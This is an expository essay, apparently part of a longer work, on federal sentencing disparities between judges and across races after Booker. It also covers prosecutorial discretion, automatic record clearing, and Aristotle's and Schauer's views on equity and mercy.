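Some researchers instead report how much of the total variation in sentences the judge accounts for, and the figures look small. Yang notes that Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found a share of 2.32% in 1984–85 and 1.24% under the guidelines in 1994–95. In the example, a defendant who draws the harsher judge spends an extra 12 months in prison, but this gap accounts for only about 1% of the variation because crimes differ far more than judges do.

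Comparing judges' average sentences can also hide disagreement. If one judge gives 20 months for fraud and 60 for drug offences, and another does the reverse, both may average 40 months. The comparison would then find no disparity, even though every defendant's sentence depends heavily on the judge.

### The first years of the guidelines

Anderson and colleagues applied their method to 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between July 1981 and December 1993. They used only offices where the mix of crimes looked random across judges, and they interviewed court clerks to check how cases were assigned. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero, because clerks randomly assign all cases, not only those that end in conviction.

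The expected difference between two judges in the same office fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. The fall was smaller in months, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

The fall is large compared with its margin of error, but its size depends on the comparison. Among judges who served both before and after the change, the difference fell from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%. The smallest estimated fall, about three percentage points, came from an analysis that left out 1988 as a year of transition, and it could be due to chance.

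The guidelines may not be the only reason differences between judges shrank. In 1986 Congress introduced severe mandatory minimums for drug crimes, which also limited judges' discretion. And about half of the cases that prosecutors filed in 1988 and 1989 did not yet come under the guidelines, partly because the guidelines covered only crimes committed after they took effect.

Parole also complicates the comparison. Before the reform, parole officials set most release dates with a table much like the one the Commission later adopted. Two prisoners with sentences of five and eight years might therefore have left prison at about the same time. The study measured the sentences judges announced, and time served may have differed less than those sentences did before the reform.

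### Sentence length and below-range sentences after Booker

The first study of what happened after *Booker*, published by Ryan Scott in 2010, examined 2,262 cases that ten judges at a single Boston courthouse had decided between 2001 and 2008. According to Yang's review, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after the Court's decisions. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the lenient and harsh judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges continued to sentence below the guideline range at their pre-*Booker* rate of about 16% of cases, while others now did so in as many as 53%.

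Ten judges are too few to represent the country, and several of Scott's results were not statistically significant. Yang later found that disparity had grown more in Boston than in the average courthouse.

Yang's own study was national. The Commission's public data leave out judges' names, so she matched the cases to other court records by details such as the date, the length of the sentence and the size of any fine. She then dropped courthouses where defendants' characteristics, such as age and education, differed between judges by more than chance would explain. This left 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses from 2000 to 2009. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also concludes that disparity doubled after the guidelines became advisory.

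The table gives results from the 2013 version. Each figure is the standard deviation of judges' differences from their courthouse average. If those differences follow a bell curve, about a sixth of judges are harsher than average by at least this much, and another sixth are more lenient by at least this much.

| Period | Sentence length, all prison cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum | Rate of going below the range without a substantial-assistance motion |
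|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, before the PROTECT Act (October 2000–April 2003) | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 percentage points |
| Mandatory, under the PROTECT Act (May 2003–January 2005) | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 percentage points |
| Advisory, after *Booker* (January 2005–November 2007) | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 percentage points |
| Advisory, after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* (December 2007–September 2009) | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 percentage points |

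In the first column, the judge's effect doubles from 2.6 to 5.3 months, which means the typical difference between two randomly chosen judges grew from about three months to about six. About half of the increase came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still mandatory and Congress was tightening control over departures, so the advisory system cannot explain all of it. In cases without a mandatory minimum, nearly all of the increase came before *Booker*.

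The last column follows the changes in the law more closely. Judges became more alike in how often they went below the range when Congress tightened the rules, and less alike after *Booker*. They diverged further when *Gall* and *Kimbrough* weakened appellate control.

Average sentence length and the rate of below-range sentences can vary independently because a judge decides both whether to go below the range and how far. A judge who takes six months off half of all sentences reduces the average by three months. So does a judge who takes 30 months off one sentence in ten. These judges would look identical in a study of sentence length but very different in a study of below-range rates.

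Over time, judges also differed more over whether to send a defendant to prison at all. In the first period, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average was 2.9 percentage points more likely than the courthouse average to impose a prison term. In the last period, the difference was 5.0 points. This matters for studies of sentence length because Yang's figures in months exclude people who received probation.

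Mandatory minimums account for a good part of the difference in sentence length between judges. Leaving those cases out reduces the judge's effect in every period, and Yang suspects that prosecutors choose charges partly based on which judge has the case. Turnover also contributed, because judges who joined the bench after *Booker*, and had never sentenced under mandatory guidelines, were more likely than their colleagues to depart from the guideline range.

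### Judges in the same city

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities under the advisory guidelines, using 143,589 cases and 413 judges from 2005 to 2017. For each case, the Commission calculated how far the sentence was above or below the bottom of the guideline range, as a percentage. For example, a sentence of 39 months where the range started at 63 counted as −38.1%. The Commission then averaged these percentages for each judge. It used this measure instead of average sentences because one judge might by chance receive more drug or firearms cases than another.

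The analysis left out cases in which the judge had little choice, such as when a mandatory minimum was at least as high as the bottom of the range. It also excluded cases with reductions for substantial assistance and cases where the range started below ten months. After these and some smaller exclusions, about half of all cases in the 30 cities remained. The results therefore describe how judges used discretion where they clearly had it, and provide little information about minor crimes.

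From *Booker* to *Gall*, the gap between a city's most severe and most lenient judge averaged 18.2 percentage points. It rose to 23.7 in the period up to September 2011 and to 27.6 in the six years after that. The Commission illustrated what such differences can mean in months with a range starting at 60 months, the national average. A judge who averages 10% above the bottom of the range would give 66 months, and one who averages 40% below it would give 36.

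A gap between two extremes can mislead, though. One outlier can make a large court look divided even when all its other judges agree, according to a Marquette University Law School commentary on an earlier ranking of courthouses. Larger courts are also more likely to have an outlier. In Chicago, the gap grew from 31.6 to 49.5 points, but the number of judges in the comparison also rose from 18 to 24.

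The standard deviation is a better measure because it reflects every judge. Across the 27 cities with enough judges, it averaged 5.8 points in the first period, 7.7 in the second and 8.3 in the third, and it rose in 23 of them over the three periods. Most of the increase came soon after *Gall*. Chicago's standard deviation rose from 7.9 to 11.0 and then slipped to 10.6, while the gap between its two most extreme judges kept widening.

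In Oklahoma City, by contrast, the standard deviation fell from 10.2 to 5.2 and then to 2.7. Some of this drop probably reflects better measurement, since the average number of cases per judge rose from 62 to 228. But even if all the differences between judges in the first period had been due to chance, the larger samples would have reduced the standard deviation only to about 5.3.

The city's judges became more alike in their sentencing even as they grew more lenient and moved further from the guidelines. Their sentences averaged 0.7% below the bottom of the guideline range in the first period and 19.3% below it in the last. Greater use of discretion therefore does not have to increase disparity, and this court's record conflicts with any account of *Booker* that predicts a uniform rise.

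The Commission's study has no figures from before *Booker*, so it cannot show how the advisory system compares with the mandatory one. Yang's data are more useful for that comparison. The study does show that the differences between judges persisted, and in most cities grew, long after the change in the law.

TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, found a similar variety among courts. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* covered 371,826 defendants from fiscal years 2007 to 2011. It compared median sentences because a few extremely long terms can distort averages and exaggerate differences between judges. Even so, the judges' medians differed by more than chance would explain in 62% of the 154 courthouses. Among four judges in Dallas, the median sentence for drug crimes ranged from 60 to 121.5 months.

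Almost a decade later, TRAC repeated the comparison in 159 courthouses. In five of them, the judges' median sentences differed by more than 60 months. In seven, the medians were identical, and in another 30 they were within six months of each other.

### When a difference is unwarranted

A difference between two judges does not show which of them, if either, is wrong. TRAC warned against treating differences in typical sentences as unwarranted disparity without strong further evidence, and it rejected lockstep sentencing. Congress told the Commission to reduce "unwarranted" disparities but never defined the word.

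In an early Commission study, the definition of disparity largely determined the result. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the study grouped cases by the factors that the guidelines treat as relevant and counted the remaining differences as unwarranted. It found less disparity after 1987, but this meant little more than that judges followed the guidelines more closely once they had to. Random assignment of cases to judges avoids this circularity because researchers do not have to decide which facts ought to matter. But it can detect only differences between judges, so the measured disparity would be zero if every judge imposed the same excessive sentence for a crime.

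Whether greater uniformity improves sentencing depends on how good the guideline is. Suppose a guideline makes the two judges who average 40 and 52 months both average 52, when the right average for their cases is 40. Before the guideline, the half of defendants who drew the harsher judge received 12 months too many on average, so the average excess across all defendants was 6 months. The guideline removes the disparity but raises the average excess to 12 months. If the right average is instead 46 and the guideline makes both judges average 46, it corrects both.

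Many critics think the federal guidelines are too harsh. One response to the Commission's study of cities, quoted by the legal news service Law360, was that the disparity came mostly from judges trying to be more lenient than overly severe guidelines. The city averages fit this view, since judges in Chicago went from an average of 10.1% below the bottom of the guideline range to 28.1% below it. Even so, the disparity is not harmless, because a defendant assigned to one of the few judges still following a harsh guideline has a stronger complaint when most defendants in the same courthouse get shorter sentences.

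Frankel thought disagreement between judges was itself a problem, whoever was right. He described judges who gave the maximum sentence to people who evaded the draft on principle, and others who gave almost no prison time to people with the same objections. A sentence is supposed to express the community's judgement of a crime, but it looks like one person's opinion when it depends so much on who is presiding.

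*Booker Rules* (Baron-Evans and Stith, 2012) defends the advisory system on broader grounds. Amy Baron-Evans worked for the federal public defenders, and Kate Stith had co-written the 1999 study that found less disparity under the mandatory guidelines. They argue that those guidelines failed for other reasons. Congress had intended judges to explain their departures so that the Commission could find and fix flaws in its guidelines. Instead, the Commission restricted departures and did not have to justify its own rules in court. In their view, *Booker* made judges' reasons count again, which improved both individual sentences and the Commission's work.

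In a 2010 U.S. Sentencing Commission survey, 75% of federal district judges said that the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing. Only 3% preferred the old mandatory system, and 8% wanted no guidelines at all. Judges have an interest in their own discretion, so their preference for the advisory system is weak evidence that it gives defendants better sentences. The low support for having no guidelines is more telling, since that option would have given judges the most discretion.

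The inter-judge studies cannot refute this defence, because they measure disparity between judges, not the quality of sentences or reasons. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, a defendant who drew a judge one standard deviation harsher than average could expect about five extra months in prison, roughly twice as many as in the early 2000s. Someone who thinks the guidelines are badly wrong may be more willing to accept that disparity than someone who thinks they are roughly right.

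### The amendment of November 2025

The guidelines kept their provisions on departures after *Booker*. A judge was supposed to calculate the range, then consider whether any of these provisions applied, and then turn to the factors in the statute. The third step made the second largely unnecessary, since a judge who found no suitable ground for a departure could grant a variance under the statute instead.

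In *Irizarry v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judge considering a variance did not have to give the advance notice that the rules required for some departures. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), departures had steadily declined over two decades as judges relied more on variances, and *Irizarry* reinforced the trend.

The Commission therefore removed the second step and deleted nearly all the departure provisions, but kept a few, such as substantial assistance, in another form. It sent the amendment to Congress on 30 April 2025 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, 2025), and the amendment took effect on 1 November.

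Suppose a judge wants to give 39 months where the range is 63 to 78. Before the amendment, the judge first had to look for a ground in the Commission's provisions, some of which discouraged or restricted the use of certain facts about the defendant. Now the judge calculates the range and goes straight to the statutory factors. Since a variance to 39 months was already possible, the amendment gives judges little new power to be lenient. But the guidelines no longer contain the Commission's detailed advice on when a case is unusual enough to justify a different sentence, so judges must work that out from the broad terms of the statute.

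## Who receives leniency when officials have discretion

Differences between judges grew after *Booker*, the 2005 decision that made the federal guidelines advisory, but this does not show whether one group received more of the new leniency than another. If one judge gives everyone 40 months and a colleague gives everyone 52, sentences depend on the judge but not on the defendant's race. If both judges give white defendants 40 months and black defendants 52 for the same crimes, the judges look the same when compared with each other, even though black defendants get longer sentences. Researchers have argued since 2010 about which group received more of the new leniency, reaching conflicting answers from overlapping federal data.

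### What counts as a similar case

Black men receive much longer federal sentences than white men on average, partly because the two groups' arrest offences and criminal records differ. To find out how much of the gap comes from officials treating the two groups differently, researchers have to compare similar cases. Their estimates depend on the stage of the process at which they match the cases.

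Most researchers compare defendants with similar guideline ranges. The range reflects the charge, the criminal record and the facts the court accepted, so any remaining racial gap arises when the judge chooses the sentence. But prosecutors choose the charge and strongly influence which facts the court accepts. If they treat black defendants more harshly, that treatment has already raised the range, and comparing defendants with similar ranges won't reveal it.

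The alternative is to compare people arrested for the same offence. A gap in their outcomes then includes the effects of what prosecutors and judges did after the arrest. However, the arrest offence only roughly indicates what someone did.

### Six studies of the racial gap

The dispute began with the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2010), which compared sentence lengths after adjusting for the guideline range. Black men's sentences were 5.5% longer than white men's in 2003–04, just after Congress had tightened control over departures. The gap was about 15% after *Booker* and 23.3% between December 2007, when the *Gall* decision weakened appellate control, and September 2009. The Commission later revised the last figure to 19.5% using data up to 2011, and it asked Congress to strengthen the guidelines again.

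This fourfold increase starts from an unusually low point. *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision* (Ulmer, Light and Kramer, 2011) covers a longer period and looks separately at who went to prison and for how long. Ulmer and Light (2011) summarise the results in *Beyond Disparity*. The gap in sentence length shrank under the 2003 restrictions, then returned to roughly its earlier level, but stayed smaller than before 1996. Black men's odds of going to prison, however, rose after *Gall*. Immigration cases accounted for more than 40% of the gap in sentence length that affected black men, so the size of that gap depends heavily on whether they are included.

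Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied legal changes that gave judges more or less freedom to depart from the guidelines. They concluded that greater freedom did not widen the racial gap in sentences and may have narrowed it. The gap did grow after the later Supreme Court decisions, but they attributed this to the increased effect of mandatory minimums.

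Suppose the guideline range is 70 to 87 months and the mandatory minimum is 60. While the guidelines are binding, the minimum has no effect because the range is above it. If the guidelines stop being binding, a judge who wants to give 45 months must still give 60. If black defendants face such minimums more often, white defendants gain more from the judge's new freedom, even when the judge would treat both groups alike.

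Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, linked records from four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence. Excluding immigration cases, they compared black and white men with similar arrest offences, criminal records and other characteristics. Between May 2003 and September 2009, the gap in sentence length between the two groups fell from about 12.7 months to 10.6, a change small enough to be due to chance.

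They also looked for a sudden change in the months around *Booker*. Judges almost immediately began sentencing outside the guideline range much more often, so if they had used their new freedom to the disadvantage of black defendants, the gap should have jumped too. It did not, and may have narrowed slightly. This method separates the decision's immediate effect from slower trends, but it cannot detect habits that judges developed over several years. The immediate effect is also hard to date precisely, because an earlier Supreme Court ruling had already left lower courts unsure whether the guidelines were valid.

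Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, compared similar defendants in the same court district before and after *Booker*, using federal cases from 1994 to 2010. The sentencing gap between black and white defendants doubled, growing by two months, or 4% of the average sentence. Black defendants became more likely than similar white defendants to receive sentences above the guideline range, and less likely to receive sentences below it. The increase remained when Yang compared defendants by arrest offence.

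It was also larger among judges who joined the bench after *Booker*. Courts assign cases at random, so a different mix of defendants cannot easily explain that pattern. Yang suggests that judges who had worked under the mandatory system had grown used to following the guidelines.

*Federal Sentencing Disparity* (Rhodes, Kling and colleagues, 2015), a working paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, covers sentences from 2005 to 2012. It compares US citizens in the same box of the sentencing guidelines table, with separate analyses for men and women, for drug and weapons cases, and for defendants who had helped the prosecution. Among men, the racial gap widened at first and then levelled off. Over the whole period, it grew by an average of 0.17 standard deviations of the sentences within a box. If that standard deviation were 20 months, the increase would be about three and a half months.

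Judges became more lenient in this period, and white men received most of the benefit, though black men's sentences did not become longer. In the largest group, men whose crimes involved neither drugs nor weapons and who had not helped the prosecution, white men's sentences fell by 0.22 standard deviations and black men's by about 0.08. The working paper has no data from before *Booker* and does not attribute the change to that decision.

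### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between the studies.

| Study | How it matched cases | Period | Change in the black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Sentencing Commission | Guideline range and type of departure | 2003–2009 | Men: from 5.5% to 23.3% |
| Ulmer and colleagues | Guideline range | Before 1996 to 2009 | Length: back to the level before 2003. Prison or not: wider for men after *Gall* |
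| Fischman and Schanzenbach | Base level of the offence | Several changes in the law | No increase from judges' discretion, but some from mandatory minimums |
| Starr and Rehavi | Arrest offence | 2003–2009 | Men: no clear change, and no jump at *Booker* |
| Yang | Details of the crime and defendant, with a check using the arrest offence | 1994–2010 | Wider by 2 months |
| Rhodes and colleagues | Box in the guidelines table | 2005–2012 | Men: wider, then level. Women: no clear change |

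Matching cases by recommended sentence can hide a racial gap. Suppose black and white men commit the same crimes, but prosecutors present the cases so that the guidelines recommend 60 months for black men and 54 for white men. If judges follow the guidelines, black men get sentences six months longer, but a researcher who compares defendants with the same recommendation finds no gap.

Later, prosecutors present all the cases alike, with a recommendation of 57 months. Judges now use their discretion to give black men 60 months and white men 54. The total gap is still six months, but among defendants with the same recommendation it has grown from zero to six. Both measurements are correct, because judges have started to treat the groups differently while the combined effect of prosecutors and judges has stayed the same.

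Something similar may have happened in the federal courts. Starr and Rehavi found that black men's final offence levels were initially about 1.2 levels higher than those of white men with similar arrests, but that this difference had shrunk by 0.9 levels by late 2009. The racial gap in sentences fell by 2.1 months when they matched cases by arrest offence, but rose by 3.3 months when they matched them by final offence level and mandatory minimum.

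Rhodes and colleagues defend their use of the guideline range by arguing that prosecutors' behaviour hardly changed during the period they studied. But in their own figures, the difference between black and white defendants' average offence levels fell from 2.6 in 2005 to 1.1 in 2012. These are simple averages, so the fall may reflect changes in the crimes that reached court. Still, the fall makes it harder to assume that a given guideline range meant the same thing throughout the period.

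The choice of method does not explain every disagreement, since Yang found that the gap grew even when matching by arrest offence. Still, her result is closer to Starr and Rehavi's than it looks. The standard error of their estimate implies a plausible range from a fall of about 5.5 months to a rise of about 1.4, while Yang estimated a rise of two months over a different period. She also found that the gap widened most after the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer more to sentencing judges, which Starr and Rehavi could not capture because they studied the months around *Booker*.

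Together, the studies do not support the claim that *Booker* quadrupled the racial gap, but they are consistent with a smaller increase over several years. The Commission's figure depends on an unusually low starting point and covers only the last stage of a longer process. Yang's comparison covers more years, but other things changed in those years, including the crimes that prosecutors pursued and Department of Justice policies.

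Stronger evidence shows that the size of the gap depends on the judge. Cohen and Yang (2018), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, studied more than 500,000 defendants who were randomly assigned to judges. The sentencing gap between black defendants and similar non-black defendants was three months wider before judges appointed by Republican presidents than before those appointed by Democrats. Judges could produce this difference without consciously considering race if they disagree about how much weight to give to facts, such as an earlier drug conviction, that are more common among black defendants.

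Sex makes a larger difference than race. Starr and Rehavi report that in a related study by Starr, men's sentences were over 60% longer than those of women with similar arrest offences and records. Women's responsibility for children and smaller roles in group crimes may explain part of the gap, but most of it remained when Starr looked only at people without children or only at cases with a single defendant. Among women, she found no significant unexplained gap between black and white defendants.

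### How discretion moves to prosecutors

Before the mandatory sentencing guidelines, a judge could impose a short sentence even when the prosecutor brought a serious charge. The guidelines gave the charge and the agreed facts much more influence over the sentence. Scholars call this "hydraulic discretion" because discretion restricted at one point moves elsewhere. Starr and Rehavi point out that prosecutors gained few new choices, since their choice of charges was already very wide. But judges could do less to counteract those choices.

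This gave prosecutors more power in plea bargaining, because they could almost promise a shorter sentence to a defendant who pleaded guilty and a longer one to a defendant who refused. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions in the early 1990s to 97% by 2004. In a 1996 survey, about 75% of district judges and chief probation officers said prosecutors had more influence on sentences than anyone else, including judges. A judge could reject the facts in a plea agreement, but only 8% of judges said they looked beyond the agreed facts somewhat or very frequently.

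*Booker* returned some power to judges but left mandatory minimums in place. Starr and Rehavi found that in federal cases from 2007 to 2009, black men were nearly twice as likely as similar white men to face a charge with a mandatory minimum.

These charges seem to account for much of the racial gap in sentences. In a sample without drug, child pornography or immigration cases, black men's sentences were about 50% longer before any adjustment. An unexplained gap of about 10% remained after the researchers accounted for arrest offence, criminal record and other characteristics. That gap halved when they also accounted for mandatory minimums in the initial charges, although their data missed many of these. It disappeared when they instead used the minimum that the judge recorded at sentencing.

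Gun charges had the largest effect. One federal law added at least five years to the sentence for another crime if a gun was involved. It added at least 30 years if there was more than one such count, which could result just from having two guns. Prosecutors had considerable freedom over whether to use this law. The researchers do not claim to have proved discrimination, because the arrest records may omit facts that justified different charges.

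Rhodes and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in drug cases, where the recorded weight can trigger a mandatory minimum. If prosecutors treated black defendants more harshly, more of their cases should have fallen just above the threshold. Among powder cocaine cases near the 500-gram threshold, black defendants were ten percentage points less likely than white defendants to be above it. For marijuana, they were 24 points more likely to be above the lower threshold. Most other drugs showed no clear difference, so there was no consistent pattern.

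A change in the law on crack cocaine gives clearer evidence. In 2010, Congress raised the amount that triggers a ten-year minimum sentence from 50 to 280 grams. The share of cases recorded at 280 grams then rose sharply, and more for black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. About 20–30% of prosecutors accounted for the increase among minority defendants. A study that averages across all prosecutors and drugs could easily miss this.

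A fixed rule settles what happens to each type of case, but someone still has to decide which type a case belongs to. For example, a rule may waive repayment of overpaid benefits only for recipients who were not at fault. Suppose a clerk records one person's late report as "failed to notify" and another's as "delay in the post", and tends to use the kinder description for people who speak good English. Software that applies the rule perfectly will then produce unequal waivers. An auditor who compares people with the same recorded cause will miss this, just as a comparison within guideline ranges misses what prosecutors did.

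### Leniency for broad categories

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study which found that defendants in Georgia who had killed a white victim were 4.3 times more likely to receive a death sentence than similar defendants who had killed a black victim. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld McCleskey's death sentence. It quoted the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate," and accepted the risk of unequal results as part of letting juries be lenient.

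The law professor Rachel Barkow disputes this trade-off in *When Mercy Discriminates*. She accepts that discretionary leniency has favoured white people. Of the 189 people President George W. Bush pardoned, all but 13 were white. But she argues that the usual remedy, restricting leniency, has made punishment more severe without making it more equal. Prosecutors disproportionately brought charges with mandatory minimums against black defendants. In 2004, the Sentencing Commission concluded that guidelines and mandatory minimums together had hurt black offenders more than the factors judges used before.

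Barkow instead proposes offering leniency to broad categories of people and checking in advance whom each criterion would exclude. A study of presidential pardons found that successful applicants were more likely to have steady jobs, a record of charity work, a lawyer, and the support of a probation officer. Many of these advantages are easier to obtain with money. If officials consider employment because it suggests a lower risk of reoffending, they could give priority to older applicants instead, since that risk also falls with age.

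Her main example is President Obama's programme for shortening prison sentences. It focused on people who had served at least ten years and would have received shorter sentences under current law. Many had been convicted of crack offences, which the law had punished especially harshly. Volunteer lawyers helped them apply. Of those who received shorter sentences, 70.9% were black, 19.1% white and 8.7% Hispanic.

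A rule's categories can also burden one group more than another. The federal rules on crack applied to everyone who sold it, but black people made up the vast majority of those convicted. Lawyers distinguish such "disparate impact" from "disparate treatment", in which an official treats similar people differently because of their race. Strict rules can reduce disparate treatment by the person who applies them, but a badly chosen threshold can spread disparate impact across the whole country, beyond the cases that any one biased judge hears.

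Barkow's proposal partly answers this objection, because she wants officials to test and redraw the categories. She criticises the Obama programme for excluding people with a "significant criminal history" without allowing for heavier policing of black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. She would keep a fixed criterion but change its effect by counting mainly crimes with identifiable victims, since drug arrests depend more on where the police choose to look.

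Her percentages are less conclusive than they appear. A programme aimed at harsh crack sentences would help many black prisoners even if officials favoured white applicants serving those sentences. Testing for such favouritism would require comparing the success rates of black and white applicants with similar cases. The figures for Bush's pardons have the same weakness, because they do not show who applied.

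Compassionate release lets federal judges free prisoners early for reasons such as serious illness or old age. It is a better test because the figures include refusals. Success rates differed by only 2.2% across racial groups, but ranged from 13.7% in one federal circuit (a group of states under the same appeal court) to 47.5% in another. Broad categories may have helped keep the racial difference small, but they left a prisoner's chances heavily dependent on where the case was heard.

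### Relief on request and automatic relief

A policy can also distribute leniency unevenly by requiring people to ask for it. Even if officials treat every application fairly, most of the people who qualify may never apply. US rules on overpaid benefits require people to request leniency, whereas Australia waives its smallest benefit debts automatically.

Criminal record clearing shows how large this effect can be. Many US states let people with old convictions apply to have them sealed or expunged, so that most employers and landlords no longer see them. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020), by J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr, found that only 6.5% of people in Michigan who met the legal conditions obtained expungement within five years of becoming eligible. To apply, people had to learn that the option existed, gather documents and fingerprints, pay fees and go through a court procedure,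 often without a lawyer.

Among people who succeeded in getting their records cleared, wages rose by more than a fifth on average within a year, and only 4.2% were convicted again within five years. These results may not hold for everyone who qualifies, because people who complete a difficult application are probably more organised and motivated than those who do not. But they give little support to the fear that clearing records makes people more dangerous.

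In 2018, Pennsylvania passed the first "clean slate" law, under which computers find eligible cases and seal them without an application. The system reached more than a million people in its first year. Michigan began automatic expungement in 2023, also for more than a million people. No petition system has reached nearly as many, and people no longer need to know the law or be able to afford a lawyer to get relief.

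However, the computers can act only on what the records contain. Many state records lack the final outcome of a case, so a search for dismissed charges will miss a dismissal that nobody entered. If a misspelt name splits one person's history into two files, the program may miss a later conviction and clear an earlier one that the law excludes. A wrong offence code can cause the program to clear a conviction it should leave or leave one it should clear.

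Even so, an automatic system can make many such mistakes and still clear more people's records than a petition system. Out of 1,000 eligible people, a petition system with Michigan's success rate would clear the records of 65, while an automatic system that missed three in ten because of faulty data would clear 700. The other 300 may not know they were missed, so they need a way to check their records and apply in person. Wrongly cleared convictions are a separate problem, and they matter most for jobs where an employer has good reason to ask about the past.

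Automatic relief also carries over any unfairness in the eligibility rule. Pennsylvania at first excluded people who still owed court fines or costs, which kept many poor people from benefiting. Legislators removed that condition in 2020. A limit on past convictions similarly keeps out many people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Automation removes the need to apply, but legislators still decide who qualifies, and police and courts still create the records that the computer searches.

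## Equity and mercy as reasons to depart from a rule

Even a well-drafted rule sometimes harms someone its makers would have wanted to spare, such as a benefit recipient who earned $400 too much. Aristotle made the best-known argument for correcting such results, and he called the correction equity. Other writers defend leniency towards people who have no claim to it, which they usually call mercy.

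### Aristotle's argument for equity

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* from the fourth century BC, Aristotle reasons roughly as follows:

1. Every law uses general terms.
2. In some matters no general statement is right for every case, so lawmakers settle for what is right in most cases.
3. When an exceptional case arises, justice requires a correction of the kind the lawmaker would have made if present.

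When a law fits a case badly, Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker, because human conduct varies too much for any general wording to fit every case. Whoever decides the case should therefore sometimes depart from the words of the law. Aristotle compares equity to a lead ruler, which a mason can bend to the shape of each stone.

Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, quotes Aristotle's example of a law against wounding. Nobody could list every kind of weapon, so the law uses broad terms. A man who strikes someone while wearing a finger ring is guilty under its wording, although he is "innocent really".

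The first premise is easy to accept, even though a legislature can pass an act about one person. Casey and Niblett imagine a machine that issues a separate command for every situation, but it would still work from a goal that its makers had stated in general terms.

One reply to the second premise is that lawmakers can write an exception into the rule for a foreseeable misfit. If the rule made an exception for people whom staff had told that the payments were correct, the woman on $30,400 would not need equity. But the exception would also cover a recipient who hid a new job when she telephoned and received the same assurance. The agency could add a further exception to exclude her, which might also produce the wrong result in some cases. Careful drafting reduces the need for equity, but only for misfits that somebody has foreseen.

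The third premise combines the question of how the lawmaker would have decided this case with the question of what the lawmaker would have written into the law, and the two can have different answers. The agency's director might forgive the woman on $30,400 after hearing her story but refuse to publish an exception for people who say that staff reassured them by telephone, because too many others could make that claim falsely.

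It also matters whether the rule's poor fit with her case was an oversight. If the agency chose $30,000 knowing that some deserving people would earn slightly more, her extra $400 is no reason to depart from the limit, since any limit would exclude some people by a small amount. The telephone call is a better reason, because whoever set the limit probably wasn't thinking of recipients the agency had misled.

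Sometimes the lawmaker intended the unjust result. Beever imagines a state ruled by the rich, with a law that obliges the poor to serve them. He reads Aristotle as allowing judges to follow the lawmaker's intention where the wording fails to express it, but not to substitute their own idea of justice. A judge in this state would therefore have to enforce the law. But a rich citizen could decline the service, and Aristotle describes the equitable person as someone who takes less than the law allows.

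Beever finds a modern example in a 1951 English case about a woman injured by a cricket ball. The cricket club paid her damages after losing in one court. The House of Lords later held that the club had not been negligent, but the club did not try to get the money back.

Under this reading, an AI system that collects debts for an agency could correct careless drafting in the agency's rules but could not change its policy. If the agency had deliberately set a low income limit, the system would have to apply it. Because the agency is the creditor, it could still choose to collect less, as the cricket club did.

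### Schauer's reply

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer raised a more general difficulty in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule makes a difference only if it sometimes leads to a decision the official would not have reached without it. An official who drops the waiver rule whenever it gives the wrong result has to work out the best result in every case, and once she has done that she no longer needs the rule. Beever makes a similar objection to the view that Aristotle let judges depart from the law whenever it was unjust. On that view, laws would be mere rules of thumb, and it would be hard to explain why Aristotle warned against changing them lightly.

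Following a rule even where it gives the wrong result can make sense, because officials make mistakes about when it does. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases. An official who may depart from it whenever she thinks the result is wrong corrects 40 of these, but she also departs wrongly in 95 of the 950 cases that the rule got right. She makes 105 errors, more than twice the 50 she would make by always following the rule. If she may depart only when the result is obviously wrong, she might correct 20 of the 50 and depart wrongly in 10 other cases. That leaves 40 errors, fewer than under either alternative.

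With these invented figures, Schauer's argument counts against unlimited equity but not against equity in exceptional cases. Schauer accepted that a rule can give way to especially strong reasons and still be a rule, as long as it holds against ordinary ones. Aristotle's account is compatible with this because he was describing exceptions to laws that are usually right.

### What a person can claim

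Someone who asks for equity claims that the right decision is in her favour. If the agency refuses, it has made a mistake, and she has grounds for an appeal. Many philosophers think that nobody can have such a claim to mercy. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a lecture in which the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez took this view, arguing that justice concerns what people deserve and that mercy is by definition undeserved.

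Perry's *Mercy* examines the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy's well-known account of mercy. Murphy holds that a person can show mercy only by giving up a right to treat someone harshly. On his account, a creditor can do this because the debt is hers, but a judge cannot, because a judge has a duty to pass the just sentence. A judge who shortens a sentence to fit the crime is therefore acting justly rather than mercifully.

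Perry tests this account on the case of Sharanda Jones, whom a judge in Texas sentenced to life without parole for conspiring to distribute cocaine. It was her first offence and involved no violence. In 2015 President Obama reduced her sentence to the 16 years she had already served, because he thought the original punishment did not fit the crime. If she deserved 16 years, Murphy's account implies that the President showed her no mercy, though both supporters and critics of such decisions called them merciful.

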